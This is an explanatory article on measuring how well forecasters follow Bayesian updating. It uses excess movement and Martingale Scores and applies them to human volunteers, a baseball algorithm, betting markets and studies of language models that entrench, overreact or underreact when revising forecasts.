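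Philosophers disagree about whether forgetting explains every apparent exception to reflection. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers toss a fair coin after Beauty falls asleep on Sunday. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between the two awakenings. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that on waking she should give heads a chance of one third. On Sunday she gives it one half, even though she knows she will give it one third on Monday. Elga presented this as a counterexample to reflection. Monton (2002) defends the principle by building on van Fraassen's treatment of forgetting.

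### New ideas and further thought

Bayes' rule also assumes that the forecaster has already considered every possibility and worked out what it implies, which real forecasters haven't done. Suppose no news arrives, but she realises that a constitutional court could block the treaty and lowers her forecast from 40% to 33%. She couldn't use Bayes' rule to make this revision, because her earlier forecast gave that possibility no separate weight, but it would be unreasonable to ignore it.

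Thinking can have the same effect without introducing a new possibility. A person asked whether a large number is prime might say 10%, do the calculation, and then say 100%. She had all the evidence at the start but didn't yet know what followed from it.

These exceptions justify individual revisions better than patterns of revisions. If new ideas lower a forecaster's treaty forecasts by 7 points on average, she can expect the next idea to lower them too, and should start lower. If ten minutes of thought usually raises her 70% forecasts to 80%, she can correct for this before she starts thinking. The Martingale Score is therefore still informative when He and colleagues use it on language models that reason without new evidence. If the later answer is better, a nonzero score shows that a simple adjustment could have improved the model's first answer.

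It can be difficult to tell whether a forecaster revised a forecast because of new evidence or further thought. Vovk observes that David Lewis's betting argument for Bayes' rule implicitly assumes that the recorded observations are the only new information. A national weather service may record only whether it rained, but it also gets data from almost 200 stations. Likewise, in a week with no news about the treaty, the forecaster may have received relevant evidence that the tester didn't record. With a language model, the tester can repeat January's question with January's documents and add only the new idea. If the model's forecast then matches February's, the idea is enough to explain the revision.

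### Passing without deserving to

The next table shows five forecasters with nothing wrong with their records. All start at 50%, and half of the events happen unless the table gives another figure. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other forecast.

| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Normalized excess movement without outcomes | With outcomes |
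|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | Yes | Undefined | 1.0 |
| Always says 50%, but only one event in five happens | No | Undefined | 1.0 |
| Moves up or down 5 points on a coin toss until she reaches 0% or 100% | No | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Updates correctly but misses every other report | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uses only the latest of 20 reports, each right 75% of the time | Yes | 29.5 | 8.1 |

A forecaster who always says 50% has zero excess movement, because her forecasts never move and her uncertainty never falls. Counting the outcome as a final forecast of 0% or 100% keeps it at zero, since that jump adds 0.25 to both movement and uncertainty reduction. Her Martingale Score is undefined because her starting forecasts don't vary. If only one event in five happens, the drift test can detect the error, since her final revisions average −30 points. If half the events happen, her forecasts are coherent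 and calibrated, but they contain no information about which events are more likely.

The same weakness affects any revision that starts at 50%. Suppose a report is right only 60% of the time, but a forecaster treats it as almost conclusive and moves from 50% to 95% or 5%. Movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.2025, so the test doesn't detect this large overreaction. The error appears only in the next revision. If that revision is to 0% or 100% because the outcome is known, its average excess movement is 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.315. A tester who has only two forecasts per question therefore can't use this test if the first is always 50%.

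Errors near 50% also have little effect on the result. If forecasts of 55% fall by an average of 10 percentage points, their excess movement is 0.01, while the same fall from 90% gives 0.08. Augenblick and Rabin note that a tester can instead measure the tendency to return to a fixed point other than 50%. This can detect a bias towards a particular belief, but the tester must know which answer the forecaster is likely to favour.

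The coin-tosser shows how someone with a wrong model can update coherently. If she believed that the coin carried information about the treaty, and that each toss justified a 5-point change, her forecasts would match a Bayesian's. They average out correctly at every step, and she eventually becomes certain. Only the outcomes show that the coin has nothing to do with the treaty. She turns out to be wrong half the time, and those errors triple her total movement. Vovk makes the general point that coherence doesn't by itself establish any connection between forecasts and reality.

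Checking forecasts against outcomes doesn't reveal that a forecaster misses every other report, because she updates correctly on the reports she does see. Augenblick and Rabin regard this tolerance of missed news as an advantage in some settings, since a Bayesian can miss a piece of news. But they add that this may not hold when someone ignores glaring evidence. The test can't distinguish someone who never saw a report from someone who refused to read it.

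The forecaster who uses only the latest report has the opposite problem. She says 75% after a favourable report and 25% after an unfavourable one. Because the reports are right 75% of the time, she is calibrated every day. But successive reports disagree 37.5% of the time, and each disagreement moves her forecast by 50 percentage points. Over 20 reports and the outcome, her movement averages 2.03, while the limit set by her initial uncertainty is 0.25. A Bayesian who used all 20 reports would usually be close to certain by the end.

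Augenblick and Rabin describe how an algorithm could make the same mistake in baseball. Suppose that teams leading 2–0 always go on to win, but teams leading 2–1 win only 75% of the time. An algorithm that uses only the current score will lower its forecast from 100% to 75% when the other team scores, although the earlier 2–0 lead already guaranteed a win. Both forecasts match the share of teams that win from that score, so the algorithm passes a calibration check. A tester can detect the mistake only by comparing the two forecasts for the same game.

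## Results for human forecasters, algorithms and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the excess-movement test to three large collections of forecast histories: volunteers' forecasts of world events, a website's win probabilities for baseball games, and prices on a betting exchange. The volunteers' forecasts moved more than Bayesian updating predicts, the website's moved slightly less, and the betting prices moved by close to the predicted amount.

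| | Volunteers | FanGraphs (baseball) | Betfair (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 291 | 11,753 | 286,257 |
| Forecasts or prices | 593,218 | 937,836 | 7,422,530 |
| Average excess movement | 0.0137 | −0.00022 | 0.00036 |
| Normalized excess movement | 1.20 | 0.931 | 1.046 |
| Size of Z | 4.0 or 4.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |

Z is largest where the error is smallest, because Z also grows with the amount of data. The 2019 draft reports Z for the volunteers as 4.04 in its text and 4.22 in its table, both far above 1.96.

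### Volunteers forecasting world events

The 3,408 volunteers took part in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2014. The organisers recruited them through the mailing lists of scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could update their forecasts at any time, which the organisers encouraged. The organisers paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. Most volunteers didn't enter a final 0% or 100% once a question had resolved, so Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to each forecast history.

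On average, a volunteer made 119 forecasts on 55 questions, or about two per question, so a typical history is two forecasts followed by the outcome. (The total of 593,218 appears to include the added outcomes, since 3,408 × (119 + 55) is about 593,000.) The average excess movement was 0.0137 over about 406,000 revisions with outcomes included, or 5,560 in total, and 0.0098 over about 218,000 revisions without them, or 2,140 in total. Roughly three fifths of the excess movement therefore came from the step between the last forecast and the outcome.

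Excess movement in that step means people's last forecasts were too confident, so the 20% shouldn't all be attributed to people swinging back and forth between forecasts.

About 64% of the volunteers had positive excess movement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they answered many of the same questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have made many of them positive at once. The correlation between volunteers' excess movement in the first and second halves of the year is more convincing. It was 0.23, whereas Bayesian updating predicts zero. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, whose individual figures are more reliable, it was 0.71.

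Augenblick and Rabin conclude that the measure captures a stable personal trait. That trait could partly be noisiness, since someone who gives erratic answers once will probably do so again. However, they think the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the full 20%. They left out data from 2015, when the organisers opened the tournament to the public and many people took part only sporadically. Excess movement was higher that year.

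### Frequent small revisions

Atanasov and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, compared how good and bad forecasters update, using data from the same tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the less accurate ones tended to stick with their first forecast or make rare, large changes.

This doesn't show that the accurate forecasters had less excess movement. Suppose one forecaster goes from 40% to 80% in a single step, and another makes the same change in four steps of 10 points. Uncertainty falls by 0.08 for both, but movement is 0.16 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Small steps can also add up to too much movement if they keep reversing. A forecaster who switches between 78% and 80% two hundred times has movement of 0.08 and is no more certain at the end.

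The size of a revision also depends on how often a person reads the news. Someone who checks once a month gets a month of news at once and should make larger revisions than someone who checks every day. Small revisions may therefore be a sign that a person follows the question closely, and the finding is a poor reason to tell forecasters to make small revisions. If a decisive report justifies moving from 40% to 80%, a forecaster who spreads the change over four weeks makes her next three revisions predictable.

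### A baseball algorithm

FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its algorithm finds similar situations in about ten years of past games and reports how often teams in that position won. In a May 2008 game, a home run that tied the score in the eighth inning raised San Diego's chance from 26.8% to 59.6%.

Across the 2006–2010 seasons, movement averaged about 0.232 per game, while uncertainty fell by about 0.249. The difference is small, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance in so many games. Augenblick and Rabin detected it without knowing anything about baseball or how the algorithm works, and they suggest several ways in which a sensible algorithm could fail:

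- **Outdated games.** Suppose teams leading 3–1 in the ninth inning won 90% of past games but win all of today's. The algorithm gives 90% when it should give 100%, so its forecasts move too little.
- **Too few similar games.** If the algorithm defines situations very narrowly, it averages only a handful of games for each, and chance differences between them make the forecasts jump around.
- **Forgotten information.** If it defines situations too broadly, it may use a fact such as an earlier 2–0 lead and then lose it when the score changes.

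The draft doesn't test these explanations, but reliance on outdated games best fits the finding that the FanGraphs forecasts moved too little. If scoring had become rarer, for instance, a lead would be safer than it was in the old games. Estimation noise adds movement, and so does forgetting in the draft's example.

### A betting exchange

Betfair matches people who want to take opposite sides of a bet. Someone who bets on a team at odds of 3 to 1 gains $3 if it wins and loses $1 if it doesn't, which implies a 1/4 probability of winning. Augenblick and Rabin used bets made during play on the winners of soccer, American football, baseball, basketball and ice hockey games between 2006 and 2014. They followed one outcome per game, the one whose first price was closest to 50%, and kept only the first trade in each minute.

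Prices moved 4.6% too much, a normalized figure of 1.046. Much of the excess seems to come from tiny trades. One person who accepts a poor price for a few pounds can change the recorded probability without changing anyone else's opinion. When the researchers dropped trades smaller than 1% of the average size, the figure fell to 1.012, and with a 10% cutoff it fell to 1.004. For American football, however, it was 1.16 with the 1% cutoff and still 1.07 with the 10% cutoff, so tiny trades can't explain all of that sport's excess.

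Augenblick and Rabin take the results as a hint that markets dampen the excess movement in individuals' beliefs. The comparison with the volunteers is suggestive at best, because the bettors had money at stake and followed games that lasted a few hours, while the volunteers forecast wars and elections with no reward for accuracy.

### When a price can stand for a probability

A test of prices checks both that the price equals the market's belief and that this belief follows Bayes' rule, so prices could fail the test if either assumption is false. For the price to equal a belief, Augenblick and Rabin require that no riskless profits remain for traders to take, and that traders value an extra dollar equally whether or not the event happens.

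The second condition is reasonable for a basketball game but doubtful for a stock-market crash. Suppose everyone agrees that a crash has a 10% chance, but an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them after one. A contract that pays a dollar after a crash would then cost

(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 18 cents.

Since the contract pays out only 10% of the time, its price must fall by 8 points on average. Its excess movement would average about −0.05, and a tester would wrongly conclude that the market underreacts.

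Traders also disagree. According to Augenblick and colleagues, earlier work shows that a price can still be read as an average belief if traders have logarithmic utility (an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the money) and don't trade speculatively. When they do trade speculatively, prices often react more to news than individual beliefs do. Comparing early and late prices in the same market requires a weaker assumption, that the relation between prices and beliefs doesn't change systematically as the market nears its end.

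### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick and colleagues asked whether people overreact to some kinds of evidence and underreact to others. In their first experiment, a computer randomly picked one of two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. It showed each of 500 participants a single card from the chosen deck, and they estimated the chance that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits, so that a card's suit could be almost worthless as evidence or nearly conclusive.

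Almost everyone revised in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Let S be the natural logarithm of the factor by which the card should multiply the odds. On average, people behaved as if this number were 0.88 × S^0.76. Starting from 50%, that formula gives:

| Correct forecast after the card | Forecast implied by the formula | Weight given to the card (1 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
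| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 72% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.7 |

The researchers' explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but only roughly judge its strength. They therefore treat evidence as closer to moderate strength than it is, overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. In support of this, the pattern was more pronounced in people whose answers were less consistent, and it weakened with practice. When the card carried no information, 96% of people correctly stayed at 50%, so they weren't revising simply because they had seen a card.

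The result also helps explain why laboratory studies had mostly found underreaction. A review of about 500 similar experimental treatments included none in which a single such signal was right less than 60% of the time, so the studies had not tested the range where people overreact.

A second experiment found the same pattern when participants started from different probabilities. It used two, three or four equally likely decks, so the chance of any one deck was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 before participants saw the card. In a third experiment, the researchers gave 500 basketball fans a situation in a game between two unnamed teams and each team's chance of winning, then told them whether the next shots went in. A basket usually changes a team's chance of winning only slightly in the first quarter and much more in the fourth. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight implied by a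 calculator built from past games, and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it.

### How opposite errors cancel

Nobody can directly measure how strong each piece of news is in a betting market, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left in a game as a proxy. News generally becomes more decisive as a game nears its end. They divided about 260,000 Betfair games into 24 time windows and, for each sport, fitted their line relating movement to uncertainty reduction. Under Bayesian updating, this line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They did the same for options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, because option prices imply probabilities for the index's level on a fixed future date.

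| Market | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 0.0009 | 0.918 |
| Basketball | 0.0018 | 0.806 |
| Baseball | 0.0026 | 0.889 |
| Ice hockey | 0.0018 | 0.945 |
| American football | 0.0015 | 0.912 |
| S&P 500 options | 0.0065 | 0.680 |

Every intercept is above 0 and every slope is below 1. In basketball, when an early window reduces uncertainty by 0.005, the predicted movement is 0.0018 + 0.806 × 0.005 = 0.0058, which is 17% too much. When a late window reduces uncertainty by 0.03, the predicted movement is 0.026, which is 13% too little. Movement goes from too much to too little around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment switched.

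These errors nearly cancel in the total. Over 24 windows, the intercept adds 24 × 0.0018 = 0.043 to movement. If uncertainty falls by 0.23 over the game, the low slope removes 0.194 × 0.23 = 0.045. The ratio of total movement to total uncertainty reduction is then 0.99, which on its own looks like nearly perfect updating. Augenblick and Rabin found the same overall ratio for basketball.

Trading noise only adds movement, so it could explain the excess in the early windows but not the shortfall in the late ones. A general reluctance to give extreme probabilities could explain only the shortfall. Explaining both requires something that changes during the game. The experiments make misjudging the strength of evidence a good candidate, though prices alone can't prove it.

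In the options data, the errors don't cancel, and total movement was too high. Prices moved back and forth for months while uncertainty hardly fell, and movement dropped to or below uncertainty reduction only in the last two weeks. Augenblick and colleagues point out in their 2023 draft that option-implied probabilities match a trader's beliefs only if the trader is indifferent to risk. In the published article, they therefore repeat the analysis with an adjustment for risk, which gives an intercept of 0.0060 and a slope of 0.733, still far from the Bayesian values.

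Anyone testing forecast histories should therefore report results by time left as well as overall. Otherwise, a forecaster with many distant questions may appear to overreact more than one with many questions about next week, even if both make the same errors. For "by date" questions, the tester should measure time left to the deadline, not to the date the question resolved. Grouping by resolution date would put every jump to 100% in the last window and leave only gradual declines in the earlier ones, creating a false appearance of drift.

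### A basketball model and a filter

Foster and Stine used movement to find and correct faults in forecasting models. Their method also works for forecasts of a quantity if the forecaster gives a whole probability distribution. The tester picks a threshold, such as 10,000 sales, and follows the probability that the final figure will be no higher. This series of probabilities, called a "threshold martingale", is a forecast history for a yes-or-no question, so its expected movement is known from the start. In a simulation of 250 such series, each starting at a probability of 75%, movement averaged 0.179, within one standard error of the expected 0.1875.

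Their main application was to professional basketball. They built two models from scores recorded every 15 seconds in 3,461 games, and tested them on another 1,161. The simple model used only the score and which team was at home. It gave a home team leading by five points a 75% chance of winning, whether the game had just begun or had ten seconds left. The better model gave the lead more weight as time ran out. Each forecast history began at 50%, before the model knew which team was at home, so movement should have averaged 0.25.

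| Model | Average Brier score | Average movement | Movement divided by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.1649 | 0.437 | 1.75 |
| Score and time left | 0.1598 | 0.377 | 1.51 |
| Score and time left, filtered | 0.1589 | 0.253 | 1.01 |

The simple model makes an extreme version of the fans' mistake by treating a lead as equally informative throughout the game. Allowing for time improved the Brier score by only 3%, and someone comparing Brier scores might have stopped there. The movement figures show that the better model still had a serious fault, because its forecasts moved 51% too much.

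The last row shows the effect of a method Foster and Stine call a martingale filter. It is based on the idea that a piece of news should keep the same weight in every later forecast. If a forecaster raises her forecast by 6 points because of a basket, but counts the same basket for only 2 points in later forecasts, at least one of those weights is wrong. The filter splits each forecast into the contributions of successive pieces of news, counting only the part of each piece that earlier news couldn't predict. It then replaces each piece's changing weights with their average.

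Suppose a model starts at 50% and receives three pieces of news, all favourable:

| | First news | Second news | Third news | Original forecast | Filtered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first | +10 | | | 60% | 56% |
| After the second | +6 | +8 | | 64% | 62% |
| After the third | +2 | +4 | +5 | 61% | 67% |
| Average weight | +6 | +6 | +5 | | |

The original forecast drops from 64% to 61% after good news, because the model now gives less weight to the earlier news. The filtered forecast rises each time. To use the filter on a new game, the tester needs complete histories from earlier games, because the average includes the weights that a piece of news will receive in forecasts not yet made.

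Foster and Stine prove that the filter never increases the expected total squared error over the whole history. In their test, it improved the Brier score by only 0.0009, and forecasts for some games got worse. It also reduced volatility, but they don't prove that it always does. It sometimes produces forecasts below 0% or above 100%. The filter uses only the original forecasts, so it can't add information that the model lacks, such as which team has the better players.

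## Results for language models

Language models have made both of the opposite errors these tests can detect. A study by He and colleagues found that models moved further towards their starting view as they reasoned. Akke and colleagues found that models changed their beliefs too much when new data arrived. The two studies used different tasks, models and ways of measuring a model's beliefs, so some of the disagreement may come from the measurement.

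### Reasoning without new evidence

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks. In the forecasting task, the models answered questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. In the opinion task, they considered statements from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. In the paper-review task, they read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a conference should accept it.

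The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They did this with no special instruction, when told to question their own view, and when told to argue only for their existing belief. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability before the first step and after each later one. The next table shows the published Martingale Scores averaged over the six models. Positive scores indicate entrenchment.

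| Task | Method | No instruction | Told to question its view | Told to defend its view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Step by step | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Forecasting | Debate | −0.014 | −0.008 | −0.009 |
| Opinions | Step by step | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Opinions | Debate | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.083 |
| Paper review | Step by step | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |
| Paper review | Debate | 0.123 | 0.165 | 0.140 |

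With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 individual scores were positive. The scores look small because each covers a single step. If a score of 0.03 held for ten steps and the forecasts moved away from 50%, a forecast of 80% would rise to about 90% with no new evidence. DeepSeek R1 showed the least entrenchment, and the other models differed little from one another.

He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results fit that conclusion, since none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. But in paper review, average scores were higher with debate than without it.

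The three negative scores for step-by-step reasoning all came from paper review when the models were told to defend their existing view, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. (The paper's average of 0.086 for step-by-step paper review matches the average of the scores with their signs removed. The average with signs is 0.057.) The scores are possibly negative because the judge's first probability was its own estimate, made before it had read any reasoning. If the model then defended the opposite answer, the judge's probability would move away from that first estimate, and the score would be negative even if the model never changed its position.

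### Entrenchment and accuracy

He and colleagues also found that setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to be less accurate, as measured by Brier score, even after controlling for task, method, model and prompt. For step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25.

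These models knew little about the outcomes, and growing confidence worsens the scores of a forecaster who knows little. If an event has a 50% chance, moving from 70% to 80% raises the expected Brier score from 0.29 to 0.34. The same move would help a well-informed forecaster who had started out too cautious, so the relation may not hold for better forecasters. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate it for paper review, where the "correct" answer is a conference's decision, which is itself noisy.

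### Learning from experiments

Akke and colleagues tested five newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) on chemistry and biology tasks that involved searching for the best recipe. One task had 1,728 possible recipes, each combining a base, a solvent, a concentration, a temperature and one of 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst). In each of ten rounds, a model chose five recipes and then received their results from an existing dataset.

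The judge in this study, GPT-5-mini, estimated the model's beliefs in each round as percentages that added up to 100%. For example, it divided 100% among 12 ligands according to how likely the model seemed to think each was to be in the best recipe. The study collected 673,702 such beliefs from 13,484 reasoning traces. After the researchers corrected for measurement noise, excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative at every step. Both results indicate overreaction, and both held for every model and dataset in the analysis.

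Movement in the first revision was about three times the average for later ones. Because movement squares each change, the typical first revision was about 1.7 times as large as a later one. The excess movement is evidence of overreaction, but the larger first revision alone is not, because the first results arrive when the model has the least information and should be the most informative.

The researchers also varied how much the models knew about the chemistry. Some prompts gave the real names of the ingredients, others gave only their chemical properties, and a third kind disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees. Overreaction was similar in all three, so the models overreacted even when they had little relevant knowledge.

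The models' choices of experiments also stayed close to past results. The models mentioned exploring new options in 92% of the traces, yet they mostly chose recipes similar to those already in the prompt. When the researchers removed the table of past results but kept a statistical tool that learned from those results, the models explored more, although their overall performance didn't clearly change. No version of the models decisively beat the average statistical method across the datasets.

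### Why the two studies disagree

The most natural explanation is that the models received different kinds of evidence. In He and colleagues' experiments, the only new material between steps was text the model had written itself. If a model treats its own argument as new support, it counts the same evidence twice and becomes more confident in its starting view. In the recipe searches, the new material was experimental data, and a model that gives those results too much weight abandons its earlier view too readily.

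Both findings could therefore come from giving too much weight to whatever has just entered the conversation. Akke and colleagues propose something close to this for their own results, but neither study tested it as an explanation for both. Akke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models overreacted to weak signals, as people did in the card experiments. A few results from a search space of thousands are weak signals, so that work would predict overreaction to them.

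The judges are a serious rival explanation. In the study of reasoning, GPT-4o received the whole list of steps at once and filled in a probability for each. Its instructions were to use only the steps up to that point, but it could see where the argument was heading. Suppose a sound reasoner moves from p to f, and the judge's figure for the start already includes a fraction k of that move. Then

recorded start = p + k(f − p)

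recorded revision = (1 − k)(f − p)

covariance of the two = k(1 − k) × variance of (f − p).

The covariance is positive, so hindsight alone creates apparent entrenchment. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for starting probabilities and 10 points for true revisions, and a tenth of each revision is already included in the starting probability. The Martingale Score is then 0.02, which is comparable to the average forecasting scores.

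He and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against three other models and two people who rated about 20 problems each. GPT-4o's probabilities correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with the models' and at 0.88 and 0.72 with the two people's. However, the other judges did the task in the same way, so they could share the same hindsight.

The judge in the recipe searches read one round at a time and couldn't see later results. Its likely error is to exaggerate a model's confidence. If a model writes that a ligand "looks promising" and the judge records 60% when the model would have said 30%, the recorded probability will fall too far after a disappointing result. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the models' choices of recipe, and again found overreaction. But these choices are imperfect evidence of belief, since a model may test a ligand precisely because it is unsure about it.

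Independent noise lowers the Martingale Score, so correcting for it, which He and colleagues did not do, would make the entrenchment look stronger. Noise could still explain part of the overreaction, because Akke and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge's errors in one round are unrelated to those in the next. If half of each error carries over to the next round, the correction removes only half of the bias in excess movement.

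The tasks also differ in that one study followed yes-or-no probabilities within a single answer, while the other followed choices among many options over ten rounds. Overconfident starting beliefs about the ligands could also look like overreaction. The disguised prompts make this less likely, because the models had no chemical knowledge to be overconfident about, but the judge might still have mistaken an arbitrary first choice for a firm belief.

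### An experiment that could settle it

To separate these explanations, a tester would have to vary the evidence while keeping the models, questions and method of measurement the same:

1. Choose yes-or-no questions whose outcomes the models can't know, and have each model reason briefly about them.
2. Ask for a probability twice, each time in a separate copy of the conversation, so that stating a number doesn't influence the later reasoning.
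3. Assign each question at random to one of three conditions: more reasoning with no new information, a new report about the question, or an irrelevant text of the same length.
4. Ask for the probability again, and use the paired answers from step 2 to remove the noise.
5. Have one judge read the same reasoning a step at a time and another read it all at once.
6. Repeat the experiment with the recipe searches.

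The tester has to choose the reports by a fixed rule, such as the first article published after a certain date. If she picked dramatic reports, even a sound forecaster's revisions might not average to zero.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Presence or absence of new evidence | On the same questions, positive scores after more reasoning and negative scores after reports |
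| Hindsight in the judge | Positive scores only from the judge that reads everything at once |
| Exaggeration by the judge | Overreaction in the judges' figures but not in the models' stated probabilities |
| Noise | Scores near zero once the tester uses the paired answers |
| Type of task | The same sign with and without reports, but different signs for forecasts and recipes |

There could be more than one cause. If the models give too much weight to any recent text, the irrelevant text should change their forecasts too. An 80% chance of detecting a score of 0.03 requires about 1,400 independent questions per condition, assuming standard deviations of 25 points for starting probabilities and 10 points for revisions.

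### Comparing models with a human crowd

A third result is that models underreact to news when forecasting. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a benchmark built from 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. A model first answers as of the day the question opened, then as of the day of the news, with the news included. The paper compares the model's revision with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

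The researchers conclude that models usually revise too little, but they tested only small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When these models stated probabilities, their revisions went in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or unchanged) in only 22–35% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which says models often get the direction right. The best model reached 49% when the researchers asked only for the direction. After reading the news, every model's forecasts were on average further from the crowd's than before.

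The evidence that the models' revisions were too small is weaker than the evidence that they differed from the crowd's. The main measure of size is the squared gap between the model's revision and the crowd's, which is the same whether the model moves 10 points too little or 10 points too much. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't report a change of 3 points, while the crowd could. The researchers also rescaled the crowd's forecasts with a formula that shrinks a rise from 60% to 80% to about 10 points. The larger models favored "unchanged" when asked for a direction, which is more direct evidence that they revised too little.

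A crowd's revision is also a different standard from Bayes' rule. The crowd had seen everything published since the question opened, while the model saw the title and headline of one article. Giving the models all the collected news items didn't help, and the two larger models then agreed with the crowd less often. Crowds can be slow to take in news, and when they are, a sound forecaster would appear to overreact by comparison.

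### Answering the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, removed outside information. They had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, so each answer became part of the text the model read before the next. They took the probabilities directly from the model's output, so they needed no judge.

Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B 40%. If writing "A" raises A's chance to 70% and writing "B" lowers it to 45%, A's average chance afterwards is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%, and the martingale property holds. If writing "B" instead leaves A's chance at 60%, the average rises to 66%, which violates the property because the model's own answers have shifted its forecast on average.

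With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. But the stable probabilities weren't necessarily accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues used the probabilities from the long sequences. Starting the sequence with five separately sampled answers reduced the drift and restored the accuracy to 78%. Training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones reduced the drift further, with mixed effects on calibration. Kim and colleagues say that the martingale property doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts.

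This result can't distinguish entrenchment from overreaction because the study measures how far the probabilities drift, not whether they move towards or away from the model's first choice. The study also tests something different from EvolveCast. A model that never changed its forecast would show no drift and have a Martingale Score of zero, but it would fail EvolveCast because it didn't respond to the news. On EvolveCast, a model could get a perfect score by copying the Metaculus crowd, including all of the crowd's mistakes.

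### Daily forecasts from live systems

None of these studies tracks a system's daily forecasts on open questions, which would be the closest equivalent to the human records. A brief search found no published test of excess movement or the Martingale Score on such forecasts in 2026. *ForecastGym* (2026), a live and replayable benchmark for forecasting agents, could provide data for such a test.

The closest available records are in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026). Its system searches the web and gives a probability after each step, but it works on past questions and finishes each one in a single session. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The system's probability started at 50%, fell to 5% after the first search, and rose to 65% when the system found information about the executive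 order renaming the gulf. The final forecast was 28%, and the website didn't make the change in time.

Including the outcome, movement in this history is 0.78, about three times the 0.25 expected from a start at 50%. One history is too little evidence to reject Bayesian updating, and Murphy chose this one as an illustration. The last drop, from 65% to 28%, came from the system reconsidering what it already knew about the site's maps, not from a new search result. Even a system with web access can therefore make large revisions through reasoning alone.

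Murphy also tried updating by Bayes' rule, using a model's ratings of how well each search result fitted a yes and a no. The most accurate version gave each result only about a third of its calculated weight. The model may overrate evidence, or full weights may count the same news several times, since search results often repeat one another. Even this version was less accurate than asking the model for a probability directly.

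Variation between runs could also distort a test of a live system. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered market questions repeatedly, its forecasts had an average standard deviation of 9.4 points without a written summary of its beliefs and 3.0 points with one. If a system starts afresh every day, noise of 9.4 points would add about 0.53 to movement over 30 revisions, which is more than twice the total movement expected for a question that starts at 50%. Noise of 3.0 points would add about 0.05.
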